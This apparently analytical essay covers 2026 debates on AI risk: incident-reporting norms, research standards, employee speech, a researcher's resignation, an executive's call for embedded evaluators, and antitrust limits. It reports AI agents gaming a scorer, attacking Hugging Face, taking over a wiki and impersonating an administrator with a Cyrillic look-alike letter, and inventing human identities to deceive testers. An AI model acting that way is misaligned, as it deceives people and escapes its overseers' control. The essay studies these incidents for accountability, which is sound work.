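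The quarrel suggests a rule for reporting incidents. Describe what the agents did and what their developer did in words both sides would accept, before saying what any of them wanted. Put the agents' own terms in quotation marks. Talk about a goal or plan when it explains several actions you can point to, and leave out feelings and death unless you are prepared to defend them as facts. For example:

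Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results might help other agents fool the scorer. One wrote, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and its staff did not know what the agents were doing.

This keeps what alarmed Patel and what angered Catalini. It also rules out some skeptical descriptions. The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes approvingly, wrote that agents "literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive." That is technically true, but it leaves out what the files were for.

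The rule isn't easy to follow. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with research but wasn't one of the investigators, told Axios (*Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, 2026) that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without humanlike language. He then compared the agents to a class of students who break into a teacher's office to rewrite their answers. His comparison is better than Patel's in one respect, because it explains the agents' goal without making them heroes.

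### Standards for the research itself

Fair conversation can't make up for bad evidence, and safety researchers have their own proposal for improving that. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, came out in July 2026. It sets out eight principles:

1. Publish plans, code and data.
2. Report failures and conflicts of interest.
3. Claim no more than the evidence supports.
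4. Have an independent team try to break important results.
5. Keep data and models available for later checks.
6. Publish criticism alongside the original work.
7. Keep a list of what remains uncertain.
8. Separate speculation from fact.

The last one is less settled than the others because the paper's scoring guide replaces it with a requirement to explain which decisions a result can support.

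Someone exploring an early idea mainly has to label it as conjecture, disclose conflicts of interest and list uncertainties, while a company that uses a result to justify releasing a model has to follow all eight principles. Researchers can withhold dangerous details or share them only with approved outsiders, but they have to say publicly that they are withholding something and when they will reconsider.

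Navaie tested some of these ideas on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also tried the scoring guide on eight papers in a separate trial. The text reports near-zero scores for independent verification in every group, but the table shows averages of 1 out of 2 for two of the four groups and 0.75 for another. A second scorer looked at only three of the papers. By the paper's own standards, this is early evidence that people can use the guide, but not that using it makes research more reliable.

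The Hugging Face investigation shows what the principles would add. The investigators disclosed their agreement with OpenAI and described the limits of their methods, as the code would require. But Cotra said they couldn't test whether the impossible tasks or the hacking theme had caused the behavior, because OpenAI had shut down the main model. An independent team would face the same obstacle. Claims that a system is dangerous need an outside check as much as claims that it is safe, though discussions of the principles usually focus on claims of safety.

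Navaie wants journals and regulators to require the code, because a company that adopted it alone would bear the expense while its competitors saved time. He also wants funders to spend 5% to 10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent results. He complains that "polite" peer review encourages deference and groupthink. Fairness and politeness can conflict, since his code would reward people for attacking one another's work.

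### The case against civility

Some critics think rules for polite argument favor whoever already has power. A company can pay staff to write patient, reasonable replies. Someone who lost a job or a medical benefit because of faulty software may not have the time or desire to describe the company's view sympathetically. If people listen only to calm speakers, they will hear less from those with the most reason to be angry.

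Civility can also create false balance. An editor who gives two sides equal space implies that their evidence is equally good, and also decides who counts as a side. The joint essay brought together two groups that both expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, but it included nobody whose main concern was discrimination or surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor say their position counts as skeptical only inside the "Silicon Valley bubble", so a reader who took the essay for the whole debate would miss many of the critics.

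The linguist Emily Bender objected to the idea of sides in her 2023 essay *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*. Journalists had asked her about a split between people who fear that AI will go rogue and those who study the harm it does now. A schism divides a group that was once united, and Bender denied that these people had ever been united. Researchers had documented harms from automated systems for years, and she thought that those warning about rogue AI had mostly ignored their work. On this view, asking critics to heal the split means asking them to treat people they hold partly responsible for harm as estranged colleagues.

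Much of this objection is right, but it counts against some rules more than others. Nobody has a duty to debate a particular opponent, and a person can be accurate while furious. The objection counts less against the duty to describe an opponent's view correctly, because that duty is owed mainly to readers. If Bender's supporters tell people that everyone worried about extinction ignores present harms, they mislead them, because some of Gary Marcus's opponents also want liability for damage AI has already done. Safety researchers also mislead their readers if they say that people who criticize AI's present harms simply don't understand AI.

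The philosophy of disagreement doesn't support false balance either. Even Elga asks for equal weight only between people who are equally likely to be right, so his view doesn't require a newspaper to give a poorly supported claim half the page. An editor can report a weak argument accurately, explain why it is weak, and give it one paragraph.

One side's greater power can be a reason to demand more from it. OpenAI holds the transcripts, the models and the records of its own security failures, so it should have to disclose far more than a critic who has only public reports. Navaie's code already applies a similar principle by requiring researchers to reveal any access that outsiders lack. If the rules required only a pleasant tone, a company could follow them without releasing anything.

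It's still a fair objection that these methods take time. Applying Rapoport's steps to a single essay can take an afternoon, and an adversarial collaboration takes weeks, which people without funding may not have. They can reasonably decline, but anyone who has declined to hear the other side's answer shouldn't tell readers that the other side has none.

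## How developers, employees and outside critics talk to each other

The methods for arguing fairly assume that both people are free to say what they think. Someone who works for a frontier developer may have signed a contract that limits criticism, may own shares that could lose value after a frank remark, and usually knows things competitors would like to know. In the summer and fall of 2026, many of these people spoke publicly anyway, and outsiders had to decide how much to believe.

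### What employees are free to say

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them, and the company released most former employees from the promise. Such a ban also makes praise less informative, because outsiders can't tell a satisfied former employee from one who isn't allowed to complain.

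In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, while much of what worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, tolerate open criticism, and not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

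Lawmakers have since granted part of this. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law doesn't protect posts on social media. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Neither law would clearly protect a researcher who trains models and tells the public that a lawful project is reckless.

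### A statement that 1,171 people could sign

Employees can speak more safely as a group. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several founders of Anthropic, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

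The wording helps explain how so many people from competing companies could agree. Signers asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and signers didn't have to give a probability. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could still sign it to have the option in case they're wrong.

People gave a wider range of reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no company will leave the race on its own and that survival depends on slowing down together. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI can do, called the recent pace a shock. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who isn't American, wanted US support for the sake of "the liberties of the free world." Only 76 signatories left comments, so the other 94% may have had different reasons.

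John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means people share a view, know that others share it, and know that the others know this too. It matters because a company that is willing to slow down will keep racing if it believes its competitors aren't.

### One resignation and the replies to it

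Jacob Coxon was much less guarded in the seven posts that announced his resignation on September 8. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, mainly at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also argued that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible developer.

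Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. Coxon did write that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but that is a measure for governments and gives a frightened reader little to do.

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the companies' staff stayed publicly silent after earlier resignations over safety. This time, current employees replied. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the worry was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wouldn't estimate the chance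 of extinction but called the pace of development "frankly terrifying."

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a private view once they see others doing so. Suppose ten employees are worried. One will speak up alone, another will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. If the second person instead needs two colleagues to go first, the first speaks and the other nine stay silent, although only one person's threshold has changed. This could explain why one resignation leads many people to voice agreement when an earlier one led nobody to. The Hugging Face incident and the July statement had probably also made it easier to speak.

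A cascade of posts doesn't show how many people hold the view, because an Anthropic researcher who considered extinction very unlikely had little reason to say so that week. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) believes a substantial group at frontier developers shares Coxon's fears, but isn't sure it is a majority. An anonymous staff survey would measure how common these fears are better than more posts would.

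The replies also reached people who weren't used to hearing such numbers. Axios reports that many took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. People inside an AI company may say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain about something unprecedented, but to outsiders it sounded like Boeing's head of safety giving a new aircraft a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An insider can reduce this confusion by saying whether a number comes from a calculation or a hunch, and what would change it.

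### Attacks on Coxon, and critics who defended him

Many people discussed Coxon instead of what he had written. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, notes that he had reportedly been at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. Other accounts give four months, but if he joined in July, as paddo also reports, he can't have been there even ten weeks. Some of the confusion was innocent. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years "working at the lab," although the article says he divided that time between two companies. Six weeks is a short time to learn what a company's staff believe, so Coxon's claim about Anthropic depends heavily on the colleagues who confirmed it. He is a better witness about OpenAI, where he worked longer.

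In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who helped popularize the term AGI, argues that Coxon had ties to effective altruism, including a scholarship, before he worked on advanced models. Goertzel concedes that the exact amount of the scholarship is "online gossip." If Coxon was already worried when he joined OpenAI, his alarm is weaker evidence that the work itself is alarming. But this doesn't affect whether he reported his colleagues' fears accurately.

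Others attacked the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, which paddo and Lambert consider normal for someone leaving with a message. Pirate Wires alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm was booking his interviews, although he had denied working with outside organizations (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*). If true, this would count against his candor about the campaign, but it would not change what Hubinger and the others wrote.

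For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult." Each became much more common right after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, but others had no known ties, and a few were on the left. Because Johnston searched for these attacks, the results can't show what share of skeptics made them. The ties are a reason to check the posts but not to reject them. Johnston accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve suspicion too.

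Two skeptics responded better. Marcus condemned what he called attempts to assassinate Coxon's character, and said it was absurd to claim that Coxon was an entry-level employee. He thought Coxon was in a position to know how people at two companies think, but not whether machines could defeat humanity. Lambert called Coxon sincere and the scapegoating useless, but considered the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

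Lambert disagrees about recursive self-improvement. He expects AI to become superhuman at more tasks, as it has at mathematics and software engineering, but to stay weak at others, so people will keep slowing the process down. He calls this "lossy self-improvement." He also thinks that working at a frontier developer distorts people's judgment, but admits that insiders have predicted AI's capabilities better than he has. A worried reader can dispute these claims without first establishing who Jacob Coxon is.

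### A chief executive changes his position

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he now wanted AI to improve more slowly (Amodei, 2026). Amodei recalls that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the danger from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a group could take over much of the internet's computers.

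He proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The essay doesn't propose a halt to training.

Amodei had already signed the July statement, so he didn't change his mind in four days, though Coxon's posts may have affected the timing. On September 13 he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agree about the danger, but Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and objected to private companies making the decision. Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing," which is too harsh, because a company that lets outsiders watch its training gives up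 some secrecy. But Amodei wants the evaluators to check practices, report incidents and help assess models, and none of those tasks includes the power to stop a training run.

Competitors replied quickly. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote only "Dario is right." Days earlier, Musk had called Coxon's warning a psychological operation, according to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Ian Duncan, 2026). He may have objected to the campaign rather than the concern, but his reply is too short to tell. Martin adds that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, a financially costlier statement than a general call for caution.

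Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values racing alone at 4, both slowing down at 3, both racing at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 when both could have had 3. Each could promise to slow down for as long as the other does, but only if it can see what the other is doing. Embedded evaluators might let them see this.

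Outside critics asked why the companies should be in charge at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine. This is a better reply than calling Amodei's essay insincere, because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. It also leads to a proposal Amodei could accept or refuse, to let someone else choose the evaluators and set the pace of development.

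That someone would probably be the government, whose help Amodei's second and third steps also need. On September 14, President Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech wrote that neither Altman nor Musk had since defended the position they had endorsed.

### Whether worried people should work at frontier developers

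Hubinger agrees with much of what Coxon wrote but stayed in the industry after Coxon left. According to Goertzel, the career-advice group 80,000 Hours has long told people who want to reduce the danger that they can take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel dislikes the movement behind the group but concedes that this "isn't a stupid idea."

People inside AI companies have influence, as Paul Christiano now does on the OpenAI board's safety committee. They also have information. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence was taken seriously because he leads the people who would write it. Some safety research also needs the newest models, which companies often keep to themselves for months. An unreleased model produced most of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident, so nobody outside OpenAI could have studied it beforehand.

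But a job can change the person who takes it. Lambert describes a "religious energy" at these companies, especially Anthropic, and thinks it distorts how anyone there sees technical progress. Shares give employees a reason to want the company to grow. The company can also point to worried staff as proof that it is careful. Coxon's complaint about Anthropic is a version of this problem. If everyone at a company believes that only they can be trusted, they will see each new danger as a reason to go faster.

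Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asks whether he and his colleagues will do so when the company goes public. The question tests their sincerity, but destroying shares wouldn't by itself make anyone safer. Critics could more usefully ask these employees what they would refuse to work on, and have them write down the answer before the shares are worth more.

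Worried employees who stay at an AI company usually argue that a less worried person would take their job. The strength of this argument depends on the job. Someone who leaves a pretraining team will probably be replaced by someone who does much the same work, so a worried person there does little extra harm by staying, but also little good unless they use the position to object. The argument is stronger on a safety team or a board, where a replacement's views would affect the work itself. It is weakest for a rare expert whose departure would slow the company down.

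Employees who leave and employees who stay can also support each other. Without colleagues still at Anthropic to confirm what he wrote, Coxon would have seemed like one more former employee with a grievance. Those colleagues might not have spoken publicly if he hadn't resigned.

### Where shared facts come from

People with different employers and fears can argue usefully about an event only if they can all see what happened. In 2026, the report by METR and Redwood Research on the agents at OpenAI did the most to make this possible. Amodei links to METR's account, and critics who objected to how others told the story still accepted its main events.

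Organizations can also report on themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of agents that invented human identities during its own security tests and used them to deceive people. Publishing one's own failure is harder than publishing somebody else's, and other testers can learn from the account. OpenAI was less open about another case Moody (2026) also describes, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. On May 26 one of them imitated an administrator's username by replacing the letter e with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. The public learned about the wiki only in early September, though OpenAI seems to have known for months.

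If companies choose which incidents to publish, readers can't tell a careful company from a secretive one. SB 53 helps a little by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify under that heading. People would learn more from a rule that also covered near misses, as they do in aviation, where pilots report mistakes that didn't cause a crash.

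Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But those supervisors answer to a regulator, and the bank can't remove them. Evaluators who come by invitation have to think about whether the company will invite them back. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that even its official supervisors were too deferential to the banks they watched.

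Evaluators' ties to the people they evaluate also matter. Huxiu, a Chinese news site that published a translation of Duncan's essay, summarizes it as saying that both groups belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. That number is hard to check, and METR and Redwood did disclose the terms of their investigation. Mandatory disclosure of interests, independent repetition of important findings, and outside supervision are sensible remedies whatever the size of the circle.

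Giving critics access would also help. All three people who read OpenAI's transcripts for METR and Redwood came from groups that study AI risk. After the next incident, a company could include a skeptic such as Lambert among the reviewers, with the same documents and the right to publish a dissent. If the skeptic agreed with the others about what the agents had done, people who distrust METR would have a reason to believe it. If not, readers would learn which facts the two sides interpret differently. Transcripts can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but OpenAI already had to solve that problem to give METR access.

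### When agreeing may be illegal

Competition law makes it difficult for a company to promise to slow down if a competitor does. The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could be one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement.

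Companies can do the same thing without having agreed to, so posts in which executives endorse one another's ideas are, on their own, weak evidence that they agreed to act together. But a plaintiff can still quote a sentence like Altman's "we will do the same." The suit therefore gives company lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer statements, which would make it harder for anyone to find out what the companies will do.

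Good motives may not help much in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society said such competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court answered that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies defending an agreement of their own would have to make a similar argument about a race.

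Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work needn't wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. A company can publish its test methods, report its incidents and give evaluators access without its competitors' permission. It would take a much larger legal risk by agreeing with competitors on how fast to improve their models.

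A broad waiver could let the largest developers use safety talks to hold back smaller ones. Clear guidance from regulators might be better, because companies would know in advance which conversations are legal, and courts could still punish those that used safety as a cover.

### Which exchanges moved anyone

The table compares what each of these acts produced. A commitment counts only if somebody could later check whether the person had kept it.

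| What people did | What outsiders learned | Commitment or change of position |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the July statement | Which senior insiders wanted a way to slow down | None from the companies |
| Resigned and warned the public | Colleagues' estimates, and that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence | A public admission, but no change in the work |
| Let outsiders read transcripts | How and why the agents attacked | Joshua Gans gave up his earlier view |
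| Published the September 12 essay | Why a chief executive had changed his mind | Two companies promised to admit evaluators |
| Posted "Dario is right" | Almost nothing | None |
| Attacked Coxon's background | Some of his earlier ties | None based on new evidence about AI |

These few cases come from one unusual season, and their separate effects are hard to isolate. Amodei, for example, had seen the July statement, the investigators' report and Coxon's posts before he published. Still, people revealed or promised the most when someone with something to lose had gone first and had been specific. Hubinger could confirm a particular claim about what his colleagues believed, and Altman could copy a particular step, but a general call for caution would have given him nothing to copy.

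The exchange also settled between the companies and some critics that the fears are sincere. Marcus and Lambert both accepted this, so they could argue about whether the fears are justified. Neither became more worried about extinction, and arguing about Coxon's motives could not have changed that.

The attacks may still have had a political effect. Johnston thinks the backlash is working, and notes that the White House joined in. Polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites, suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the previous year. A resignation can attract that kind of attention, but lawmakers who want to use it need duller material, such as incident reports and evaluators' findings.

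The promise to admit evaluators is the easiest of these commitments to announce and then not carry out. Anthropic and OpenAI could prevent that by publishing the evaluators' start date, who chooses them, who can dismiss them, and what they may publish without the company's consent.
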